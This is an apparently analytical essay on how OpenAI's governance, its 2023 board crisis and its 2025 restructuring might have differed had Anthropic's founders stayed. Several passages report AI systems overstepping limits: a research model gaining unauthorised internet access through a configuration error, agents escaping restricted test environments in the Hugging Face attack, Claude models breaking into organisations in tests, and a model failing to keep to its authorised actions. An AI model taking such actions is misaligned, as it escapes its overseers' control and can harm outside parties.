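OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its most advanced models several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack it suspended some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Amodei had not yet published his essay, so it cannot have prompted either decision.

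The next pause began eight days after the essay, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

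In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Incidents and bad test results explain these decisions much better than competition does. Each time, OpenAI could point to a specific failure, and stopping gave its competitors time to pull ahead. Altman's promise may have made it harder to carry on as normal in September, but a model had just got onto the internet without permission, which was reason enough to stop.

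OpenAI also influenced Anthropic. Amodei says he wrote the essay because of OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face and because of how much AI had begun to speed up its own development. OpenAI's accident had therefore helped to produce the commitment that Altman matched. Such accidents might still have happened if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, since Claude models broke into real organisations during tests at Anthropic.

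### Would someone else have raced OpenAI?

Some critics of Anthropic think the split started the AI race. They argue that newer companies such as xAI and Inflection would not have raised so much money so quickly if Anthropic had not intensified the competition. Others reply that ChatGPT's success would have drawn Google, Meta and Musk's xAI into it anyway.

For the years after 2022, the second group has the better argument. Google hurried out Bard in response to ChatGPT, and Musk had his own quarrel with OpenAI. According to Reuters, Anthropic also spent about three years catching up, so for much of that time OpenAI had more reason to fear another competitor. The critics' case is strongest for the weeks before ChatGPT's launch. If OpenAI had waited until March 2023, everyone else would probably have started a few months later too.

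Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have faced most of the same pressure to hurry but much less outside pressure to be careful. Google or xAI could still have pushed it to release models faster, and one of them might have built a coding tool good enough to worry it. But Altman could match a promise about evaluators only because another company had made one.

Losing the pressure to be careful would have mattered little up to 2026, because that pressure had achieved so little. It gave OpenAI a safety framework that the company might well have written anyway and a limited evaluation programme that it had already begun to test. The pressure to hurry led OpenAI to release ChatGPT up to four months earlier and later to move people and money into Codex. On balance, competition from Anthropic made OpenAI somewhat faster and more commercial, and slightly more open to inspection.

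If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI without new powers, they would have had to argue with Altman from within to replace the modest pressure that Anthropic exerted as a rival. With a veto over releases, they could have done far more than any outside evaluator, who can publish a warning but cannot stop a launch. If they had left in 2023 instead, OpenAI would already have had ChatGPT, and their new company would have joined a race already under way.

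## Would the 2023 board crisis have gone differently?

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed four days later to take him back. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, the crisis could hardly have happened the same way, because their departure changed who sat on the board and one of the quarrels before the firing was about Anthropic. But their presence would not necessarily have made the board stronger, and they would more likely have fought Altman earlier and lost.

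### The case against Altman

Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, wanted Altman removed long before the board acted. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which contains much of his October 2025 testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman.

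Several directors left in 2023, and Sutskever saw an opportunity. In late September he emailed Helen Toner, a director he rarely spoke to outside meetings. On the phone he did little more than hint that she should talk to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey quoted in lennxa's *The Real Story Behind Sam Altman’s Firing From OpenAI*. He was soon discussing Altman with Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the three directors who did not work at OpenAI.

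The three independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he compiled a 52-page memo, mostly from Murati's screenshots. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it to the directors as a disappearing email, but not to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He also wrote a memo criticising Greg Brockman.

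thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, goes through the complaints in Hagey's article:

- Brockman reported to Murati but went over her head to Altman whenever they disagreed. After she complained, Altman brought the head of human resources to their private meetings until she said she would not take her criticisms to the board.
- Altman promised both Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct OpenAI's research.
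- He did not tell the board that he owned OpenAI's investment fund, an arrangement he called temporary and made for tax reasons.
- He told directors that a safety panel had approved features it had not approved, and did not warn them that ChatGPT was about to launch.

Murati and Toner later gave similar accounts in court. Murati was concerned that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Toner testified that the board acted on a pattern of behaviour rather than any single incident (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Altman told the jury that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the misunderstandings (California Insider).

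The memo was long but poorly sourced. Sutskever admitted that he had taken Murati's word for much of it and had not spoken to the other people in her stories. Murati had heard one of those stories, about why Altman had left his previous job, from another executive, whom Sutskever never asked about it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". However, he had little reason in 2025 to make Altman look worse. His OpenAI shares were worth about $5 billion that November, according to Republic World, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His testimony that he had wanted Altman dismissed is therefore more credible than most of what the rivals have said about each other.

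### What the split had to do with it

Toner was on the board because of the split. Holden Karnofsky could hardly remain an OpenAI director once his wife, Daniela Amodei, was running a competitor. He resigned in 2021, and Toner, who had been associated with his philanthropy, took his seat.

In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues published a paper that compared Anthropic favourably with OpenAI and praised Anthropic for delaying Claude's release. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point told Altman that he supported removing Toner. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley also wanted Toner to leave, which McCauley had never said. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley described the episode at the trial. Thezvi, who sides firmly with the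 board, thinks this lie alone would have justified firing Altman.

If Anthropic's founders had stayed, Toner would probably not have been a director, and she could not have praised Anthropic because it would not have existed. But the campaign against Altman began before the quarrel over her paper. Sutskever had called her in late September, before the paper came out, and he had doubted Altman for at least a year. The quarrel probably helped persuade the independent directors to remove him. Without it, they might have taken longer to decide or settled for a warning.

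Sutskever's memo also described quarrels from when Anthropic's founders were still at OpenAI. Under the heading "Pitting People Against Each Other", he listed "Daniela versus Mira" and "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". He wrote that Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and that Altman had neither agreed nor refused. This goes further than the demand Hagey and Jin describe, which was that Amodei not have to work with Brockman. Sutskever admitted that he did not know the exact conditions, but he thought they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

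Amodei and Sutskever came to distrust Altman most, but they were not natural allies. Farrow and Marantz, who read both men's notes, write that Amodei and Sutskever were never close friends, though they reached similar conclusions. While both were at OpenAI, Sutskever had as much reason to fear losing control of research to Amodei as to resent Altman.

### Five days in November

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when Sutskever told him by video that the board had fired him. In 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which retells the story from Karen Hao's book, Altman asks how he can help. The board's only public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman resigned from the company the same day.

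Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, learned that the board was firing Altman moments before it happened. Thrive, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and let employees sell shares worth millions of dollars. Farrow and Marantz report that within hours Thrive suspended the deal and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman came back.

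By Sunday, Murati was also trying to bring Altman back. Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* includes texts from that evening in which Altman asked her how her talks with the directors were going. She replied that they had explained why he could not be chief executive and wanted somebody else in place that night. They appointed Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch. Towards midnight, news broke that Altman would lead an AI research group at Microsoft, with hundreds of employees expected to follow, according to The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*.

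On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to resign and join Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati signed first, according to 中国企业家杂志, and Sutskever also signed. He later said he thought OpenAI would not survive unless Altman returned.

The board gave in on Tuesday. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former Facebook executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard. Farrow and Marantz quote a text in which Altman had proposed this board to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, with Taylor to handle an investigation.

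The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation, and in March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman would stay. OpenAI acknowledged a breakdown in trust in a statement of about 800 words but did not publish a report. People involved told Farrow and Marantz that the lawyers had never written one and had briefed Taylor and Summers orally. Some of the lawyers called the review careful and comprehensive, and Taylor called it thorough and independent. Without a written report, outsiders can't use the review to decide whether the memo's accusations were true.

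### The call to the Amodeis

On the weekend after the firing, the directors considered handing OpenAI to Anthropic's founders, who had left it. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made first contact, but Palazzolo reported that the directors approached Anthropic.

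The board then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. Sutskever recalled that the Anthropic side was excited but raised practical obstacles, which he could not identify. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. TMTPost's *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* says the board "seriously discussed" the merger and making Dario Amodei chief executive, but Sutskever testified that the talks were extremely brief.

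The call is the best evidence that the board would have wanted Amodei as a successor if he had stayed. The board turned to him even though he ran a competitor with its own investors and staff. Most of the likely practical obstacles would not have existed if he had still been a vice president at OpenAI. But Sutskever, whose vote had made the firing possible, did not want OpenAI under Anthropic's leadership, and he might not have voted to put Amodei in charge.

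### Counting the votes

The board had six members in November 2023. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were against Altman, and the other two were Altman himself and Brockman. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had left earlier that year. All three were Altman's allies according to thezvi, who thinks Altman made an extraordinary mistake by letting them leave without replacing them.

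The table shows how the vote might have gone with different boards, assuming that Altman, Brockman and the three allies would all have voted to keep Altman, and that a tie would have let him keep his job.

| Board | To fire Altman | To keep him | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six directors of November 2023 | 4 | 2 | Fired |
| The six plus one departed ally | 4 | 3 | Fired |
| The six plus two departed allies | 4 | 4 | Stays |
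| The nine directors of early 2023 | 4 | 5 | Stays |
| Karnofsky in Toner's seat, voting to fire | 4 | 2 | Fired |
| Karnofsky in Toner's seat, voting to keep | 3 | 3 | Stays |
| Karnofsky in Toner's seat, Sutskever voting to keep | 3 | 3 | Stays |
| The nine of early 2023, with Karnofsky for Toner and Sutskever voting to keep | 3 | 6 | Stays |

Karnofsky would probably have voted as Toner did, in which case having him on the board instead of her would have changed nothing. According to Farrow and Marantz, he had objected to creating the capped-profit company, and notes from the time record him voting against it. But OpenAI's minutes record an abstention, which several employees also remember. He had also been hearing about Altman from his wife and brother-in-law for years.

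But if the plan was to give Altman's job to Amodei, Karnofsky would have had an obvious conflict of interest and might have had to abstain. That would have left three votes to two, which is a majority of the votes cast but not of the six directors. The firing might then have depended on the wording of OpenAI's bylaws.

The departures of Altman's allies mattered more than Karnofsky's. Hoffman and Zilis left in March 2023 and Hurd that summer. Until March, Altman's opponents had at most four of the nine votes. Sutskever remembered the three leaving for various reasons, and none of the obvious ones involved Anthropic. Hurd, for instance, was running for president. Had they stayed, Anthropic's founders could not have relied on a majority against Altman before the spring of 2023, and even then they would have needed Sutskever's vote.

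That vote would have been less certain if Amodei had still worked at OpenAI. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey, Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman when Altman promised Pachocki control of the research that Sutskever thought was his. If Amodei had still been vice president of research, he would have been Sutskever's main competitor instead of Pachocki, and Sutskever might have needed Altman's protection. In that case, by staying, Anthropic's founders would have kept Altman in his job.

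### Why did the staff sign?

Employees may have signed the letter because they trusted Altman or because they wanted to protect their shares. Their motive matters here because a popular successor might have won over employees loyal to Altman but could not alone have brought back Thrive's money.

Altman and Brockman were popular leaders, as The Pragmatic Engineer notes, and the board had given the staff no good reason to support the firing. Thezvi thinks the board kept quiet largely to protect Murati as its source, yet when it asked her to take over, it did not tell even her why it had fired Altman. Toner made things worse at a meeting with executives who argued that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. Sutskever testified that she replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission.

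Altman helped organise the pressure on the board. Shortly before midnight on Sunday, Murati texted him that she agreed to his proposal. He replied that the staff needed "a petition of everyone saying they will quit and join", and that if it didn't work they would still have the computing power and the intellectual property. Earlier that evening he had asked Murati whether the team should send its letter, so some employees had already thought of writing to the board. Farrow and Marantz add that people who hesitated to sign got pleading calls and messages from colleagues.

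Employees risked little by signing, since Microsoft offered jobs to everyone who left, but they could have lost the Thrive deal by refusing. It is therefore hard to interpret the fact that 91 percent signed. Murati and Sutskever signed too, although together they had assembled the case against Altman. Fortune (2025) relays Hao's report that Murati had told colleagues she was not comfortable with Altman leading OpenAI to AGI. Both seem to have signed because they thought the company would otherwise collapse, and many less senior employees may have thought the same.

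In June 2026 Murati still said that OpenAI would very likely have fallen apart if she had not acted, 凤凰网科技 reports. Toner, who disagrees about Murati's role, testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind. If Toner is right, a determined interim chief executive could have held much of the staff together. *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion article in Scientific American, argues instead that no nonprofit board could have withstood so much money.

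The timing of Thrive's decision supports the article's view. Thrive suspended the deal within hours of Altman's removal, when the new chief executive was Murati, who ran much of the company and had the staff's respect. Thrive was evidently reacting to the loss of Altman rather than to a poor choice of replacement.

Fear of Anthropic also played a part. On Sunday evening Altman asked Murati whether the directors wanted OpenAI's intellectual property to go to Anthropic, because "that's what team thinks". She answered that they just did not want his hand on AGI. The directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, so the suspicion had some basis. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, employees could not have had this fear, but they might have suspected a takeover by Amodei's faction instead.

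### Three ways it could have gone

#### An earlier confrontation

If Anthropic's founders had stayed, they would probably have challenged Altman before November 2023. Amodei already distrusted Altman in 2020, and Sutskever did not start looking for someone to replace him until much later. With a direct line to the board, Amodei could have corrected what Altman told the directors about safety approvals in December 2022. He could have spoken from his own experience, whereas Sutskever had to rely on Murati.

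In 2021 or 2022, Anthropic's founders would have faced a board on which Altman's allies had a majority. A threat by the GPT-3 team to resign might have won concessions, as a similar threat reportedly did over the countries plan, but it would not have removed Altman. After losing such a fight, the founders would most likely have quit and started Anthropic a year or two later than they did.

#### A firing that holds

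The firing could have held only if Anthropic's founders had stayed until the board shrank, kept Sutskever's vote and then persuaded the staff and investors to accept Amodei. He would have had advantages that Shear lacked. He had led the work on GPT-3, many of the researchers would have worked for him, and Microsoft had known him since 2019, when he helped pitch OpenAI to Bill Gates. If even a third of the staff had refused to sign, about 250 people would have remained to run the company, and the directors' threat to let Altman go would have been much more believable.

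Karnofsky's family ties to the Amodeis would have been a serious weakness. In 2020, Altman had accused the Amodeis of plotting against him. If Karnofsky had then voted to replace him with Dario Amodei, Karnofsky's brother-in-law, the vote would have seemed to prove it. OpenAI's lawyer pursued a much weaker connection in 2025, when she asked Sutskever to confirm that Toner had been linked to Karnofsky's philanthropy and that Karnofsky was married to an Amodei. Sutskever also said the board had rushed the firing because it was inexperienced. Karnofsky, a director since 2017, might have insisted on a better plan, but he would have had to ignore his conflict of interest to run the process.

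#### The same reversal

Thrive and Microsoft would have had the same reasons to want Altman back, and the staff would have had the same shares to protect. Amodei might have calmed Microsoft more quickly than Shear did. But he would never have run a company, and investors would not yet have shown the trust in him that they later showed by funding Anthropic. Murati's experience also counts against him, because the board chose her, a respected insider, and she spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. Amodei would have been less willing to do that, so the stand-off might have lasted longer and split the company.

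If Anthropic's founders had an even chance at each of three steps (staying until the autumn of 2023, then securing a board majority, then winning over staff and investors), the chance of Altman being removed for good would have been about one in eight. These numbers are guesses, and the first is high if the founders had gained no new powers. A direct line to the board and a veto over releases would have given them better reasons to stay and more ways to prepare the directors. But Amodei's veto would not have helped in the crisis itself, because it could not stop Altman's supporters from leaving, as they were threatening to do.

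If Anthropic's founders had quit in the summer of 2023, Karnofsky would presumably have resigned then, leaving five directors. Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley could still have fired Altman by three votes to two, but one new director friendly to him would have made the vote a tie.

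## Could they have blocked the for-profit restructuring?

Anthropic's founders could hardly have kept the capped-profit company as it was, and they had little reason to try. Even without their help, the attorneys general of Delaware and California stopped the most drastic part of the plan, which was to end the nonprofit's control. If the founders had stayed, they might have won the nonprofit a better price or a more independent board.

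### From the December plan to the October deal

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would receive some of those shares, at a valuation set by independent advisers. The new company would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in health care, education and science.

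OpenAI's reason for restructuring was to raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, the same figure Amodei used in his 2021 plan for Anthropic. By 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions, and OpenAI wrote that investors on this scale wanted conventional shares. It also complained that the existing structure did not let its board directly consider those investors' interests, though in 2019 it had presented much the same restriction as a safeguard.

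Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI two months earlier, saw "red flags" in the restructuring plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). The plan did not explain who would have voting rights, and he feared that a well-funded charity alongside the company would make it easier for OpenAI to become a "normal company". Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, also criticised the plan.

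On 5 May 2025 OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but it still intended to remove the caps on investors' returns. In a letter to employees that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the caps had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but did not in a world with many AGI companies. He named Anthropic as one of the laboratories that had made the public benefit corporation the standard structure. Anthropic's founders had therefore helped his case by leaving and creating both a competitor and a precedent. Without them, he would still have had other examples, including Musk's xAI.

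OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the final stakes:

- The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent, worth about $130 billion.
- Microsoft held roughly 27 percent.
- Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

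| | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's directors | Not stated | The Foundation alone |
| Investors' returns | No cap | No cap |
| What the nonprofit does | Charity | Controls the company and does charity |
| What directors must consider on safety | The mission, balanced against other interests | Only the mission |

Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, called the May version "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. That is fair about control but not about money. Under the old rules, the nonprofit owned everything above the investors' caps. Suppose, hypothetically, that the caps had allowed investors and staff a total of $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have got nothing under the old rules but would get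 $260 billion from a 26 percent stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have got $4 trillion under the old rules but would get $1.3 trillion now, plus whatever the warrant brought in. The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse if AGI makes it richer than any company in history, which is the case OpenAI had designed the caps for.

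### A veto over releases, five years late

The attorneys general also secured a power much like the one Amodei reportedly asked for in 2020. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit. It oversees how the whole enterprise develops and releases models, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but has no vote.

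The committee answers to the board, whereas Amodei had wanted a safety team under his leadership to hold the veto. Directors meet occasionally and depend on what managers tell them. A vice president of research would know about a risky model months before it was ready.

Critics doubt that the nonprofit's powers mean much. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The board did try once, by firing Altman in 2023, but the attempt lasted four days, which supports Weissman's conclusion better than the reason he gave.

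### Who could say no?

Five groups could have stopped the restructuring or made it much harder.

The restructuring needed the approval of the nonprofit's board, which was unanimous. Most of the directors who opposed Altman in 2023 had left, and Fast Company (2025) described their replacements as more aligned with his goals.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more power over the restructuring than anyone else outside OpenAI. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on 9 October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta supervises charitable assets. Either could have gone to court to stop the plan, although it didn't require their vote.

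Judges could have blocked the deal or undone it afterwards, but only if somebody sued. The judge in Musk's case called his request for an early injunction "extraordinary and rarely granted". Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes her as deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials.

Microsoft also had to approve the new structure, and it did. Its new contract with OpenAI included rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 and a commitment by OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of cloud services (Microsoft, 2025). In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

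Investors wanted the conversion. In October 2024 they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI, at a valuation of $157 billion, on terms that let them ask for the money back if it had not changed its structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* reports that only some of the investors had this right, and that they could also renegotiate.

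SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, set tougher terms the following March. It agreed to arrange up to $40 billion, with co-investors supplying as much as $10 billion of that. The first $10 billion was due in April 2025. According to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" (the rules on who gets paid, in what order and how much) by the end of the year, or in some circumstances early 2026. If OpenAI missed the deadline, the second payment would be only $10 billion, so missing it could have cost OpenAI $20 billion.

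SoftBank's condition concerned the caps and did not require OpenAI to leave the nonprofit's control, so the May retreat did not endanger the money. McKay wrote in *OpenAI Reverses Course on Corporate Structure, Will Keep Nonprofit Control* that some of the 2024 investors might reclaim their $6.6 billion or earn 9 percent interest if the retreat displeased them. Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us". SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025, two months after the deal closed.

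The deadline nonetheless helped anyone who could cause a delay. OpenAI knew that Jennings and Bonta could get concessions without winning a lawsuit, simply by continuing to ask questions until December.

Employees, even one as senior as a vice president of research, had no formal power to block the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI makes his consent conditional on the approval of the nonprofit's board and mentions no staff vote. Employees' shares also give them no say in choosing the company's directors. Only the holder of Class N stock can choose them, and the Foundation holds all of it. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still control the board.

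### What outside pressure achieved

In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Steven Adler and Rosie Campbell, asked to file a brief in Musk's case. They argued that taking control away from the nonprofit would violate OpenAI's mission. None of Anthropic's founders was among them.

The same month, campaigners at Not For Private Gain published *An Open Letter* to the two attorneys general. They wanted OpenAI to explain how the plan would advance its charitable purpose. Altman had told Congress in 2023 that the company's governance safeguards were important to its mission, and the campaigners asked why the same safeguards had become obstacles a year later. The attorneys general were deciding whether to use their power to protect the charitable purpose, and the campaigners warned them that the restructuring would take that power away.

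OpenAI announced its retreat within weeks, and credited "civic leaders" as well as talks with the attorneys general. Jennings's office attributes it to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Politicians have a motive to claim credit, but her account is more convincing because she had been investigating for seven months and could have sued, which most of the civic leaders could not. The letter and the brief probably helped by giving the officials arguments and showing them that people who knew OpenAI well were worried.

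Some opponents were easier to dismiss because they competed with OpenAI. Meta also urged Bonta to block the conversion, according to The News International, and Musk had his own AI company.

Musk was the only opponent who got to trial. He wanted the court to unwind the restructuring, remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership, and award damages that reports put at between $79 billion and $150 billion. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that Musk's claim that Microsoft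 had helped OpenAI break its promises failed for the same reason.

Musk said correctly after the verdict that nobody had ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. The jurors found that these claims were filed too late, so under the verdict form they had to skip that question, as a Chinese-language commentary on the legal site Mondaq explains. By August he had asked for a final judgment on the claims so that he could appeal at once, but the judge had not granted one. His antitrust claims were still pending, and a mediator was trying to settle the whole case.

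The verdict would have made it hard for any founder who had stayed to win a lawsuit over OpenAI's early dealings with Microsoft. Musk could argue that he had been an outsider since 2018, but Amodei had known about the merger provision since 2019, so his three-year deadline to sue would have passed in 2022.

### What the founders could have added

#### A seat on the board

One more sceptical director would not have defeated the plan, because the others could have outvoted him or her. But the attorneys general were reading the board's papers, and they would have found it hard to ignore a director who told them that the nonprofit was selling its rights too cheaply. With a director dissenting, OpenAI also could not have advertised a unanimous vote.

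OpenAI could put someone like Anthropic's founders on a board without the founders staying. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment team until early 2021, to its board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics, says he became the second of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board. It calls this the bare minimum that the agreement required, and notes that the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline and amid an uproar over the Hugging Face attack. The appointment still gave a seat to someone who cares about the dangers of AI and had left OpenAI five years earlier.

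#### Testimony from inside

The founders could have done the most here. Bonta's office agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, and recorded that it was "expressly and solely" relying on OpenAI's information and assurances. A serving vice president who could show that OpenAI had left out something important would have given Bonta a reason to reopen the talks as SoftBank's deadline approached.

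The twelve former employees could describe what OpenAI had promised them, but most had been too junior to know what Altman told the board or Microsoft. Amodei had kept notes on that. His evidence would also have counted for more from inside the company than from a competitor. But the attorneys general already had professional advisers and more than a year to ask for documents, so he might have told them little they did not know.

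#### A threat to resign together

OpenAI's staff forced the board to reverse itself in 2023 by threatening to leave, but they were defending the value of their shares. The restructuring made those shares more valuable, since the old profit caps had applied to employees as well as investors. Anthropic's founders would have had to ask their colleagues to turn down a lot of money, and to give up some of their own.

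Investors had also shown that resignations wouldn't stop them from investing. Mira Murati, Bob McGrew and another research leader, Barret Zoph, all announced their departures shortly before the 2024 round closed, and OpenAI still raised $6.6 billion. A walkout by the team behind GPT-3 would have been a disaster for the company in 2020, but only a brief embarrassment by 2025.

### Would they have objected at all?

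Anthropic's founders had worked for OpenAI's capped-profit company from 2019 and built GPT-3 with its investors' money. Karnofsky, then a director, had objected to creating the company. When the founders could choose any legal form, they made Anthropic a public benefit corporation with ordinary investors and no cap on returns. They would have had little credibility telling a judge in 2025 that OpenAI must not do the same.

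The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic never promised donors that it would be a charity, whereas OpenAI had raised $137 million in cash on that basis. Someone can approve of founding a PBC and still object to turning a charity's property into one. The founders also gave Anthropic a trust that is meant to elect most of its directors, so they evidently did not believe that PBC status was enough to hold a company to its mission. The December 2024 plan contained nothing comparable, so they could have opposed it without hypocrisy.

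They would then have been asking for roughly what the attorneys general obtained anyway, so they would have needed to get more to make a difference. They could have pushed for a majority of directors who served only the nonprofit, instead of the two out of 11 in the actual deal. They could also have asked for a nonprofit stake larger than 26 percent, or for the profit caps to remain on shares that investors already held. SoftBank and the 2024 investors would have fought hardest over the caps.

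Amodei might also have tried to save the merge-and-assist clause. The memorandum requires the company to publish OpenAI's 2018 charter, which contains the clause, but publication does little to enforce it. After failing to protect the clause in 2019, he would have been the obvious person to ask the attorneys general for a stronger safeguard.

Better terms would not have guaranteed a safer company. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Jennings served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in the autumn of 2026. On 16 November Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack, which he blamed on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards.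 Bonta's complaint relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which he could have used against an ordinary company. The agents also escaped during testing, before the safety committee had a release to halt. The committee could have demanded safer tests, but only if someone had told it the tests were dangerous.

If the founders had stayed without new powers and lasted until 2025, they could have testified and might have won a few more independent directors. They probably had less than a 10 percent chance of lasting that long, given how badly they were getting on with Altman in 2020.

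If Anthropic's founders had stayed on their own terms, Amodei's veto over new products would not have applied to a change in the company's shares. He could have threatened to hold up a profitable launch until the nonprofit got a better deal, but that would have abused a power meant for safety, and Altman would have told the board so. The direct line to the board would have been more useful, if the directors had been willing to listen.

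If Anthropic's founders had left in 2022 or 2023, they would have been running a competitor by the time OpenAI published its restructuring plan. Bonta could then have treated their objections as a competitor's, like those from Musk and Meta.

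## Would Microsoft's money have sidelined them anyway?

Investors set deadlines for OpenAI's restructuring, while employees had no vote on it. That imbalance suggests a broader argument, that Anthropic's founders would have lost their influence at OpenAI whoever ran it, because the company needed so much of other people's money. The argument has four steps:

1. Larger language models work better, but they need more computing power.
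2. Computing power on that scale costs more than donors will give, so the laboratory needs investors.
3. Investors expect a return, so the laboratory has to sell products.
4. Managers who bring in capital gain power, and managers who ask for delay lose it, because delay costs money.

If all four steps are right, a more candid chief executive than Altman would have sold much the same products at about the same time. The first three steps are hard to dispute, but the fourth is weaker than it looks, at least for the years before 2023.

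### How the bill grew

In 2017, while training software to play Dota 2, OpenAI found that it needed far more computing power than it had expected. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever wrote that hardware spending would have to rise exponentially every year, though he thought AGI might require less than $10 billion in hardware. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, described Microsoft's first $1 billion as petty cash compared with what OpenAI would need.

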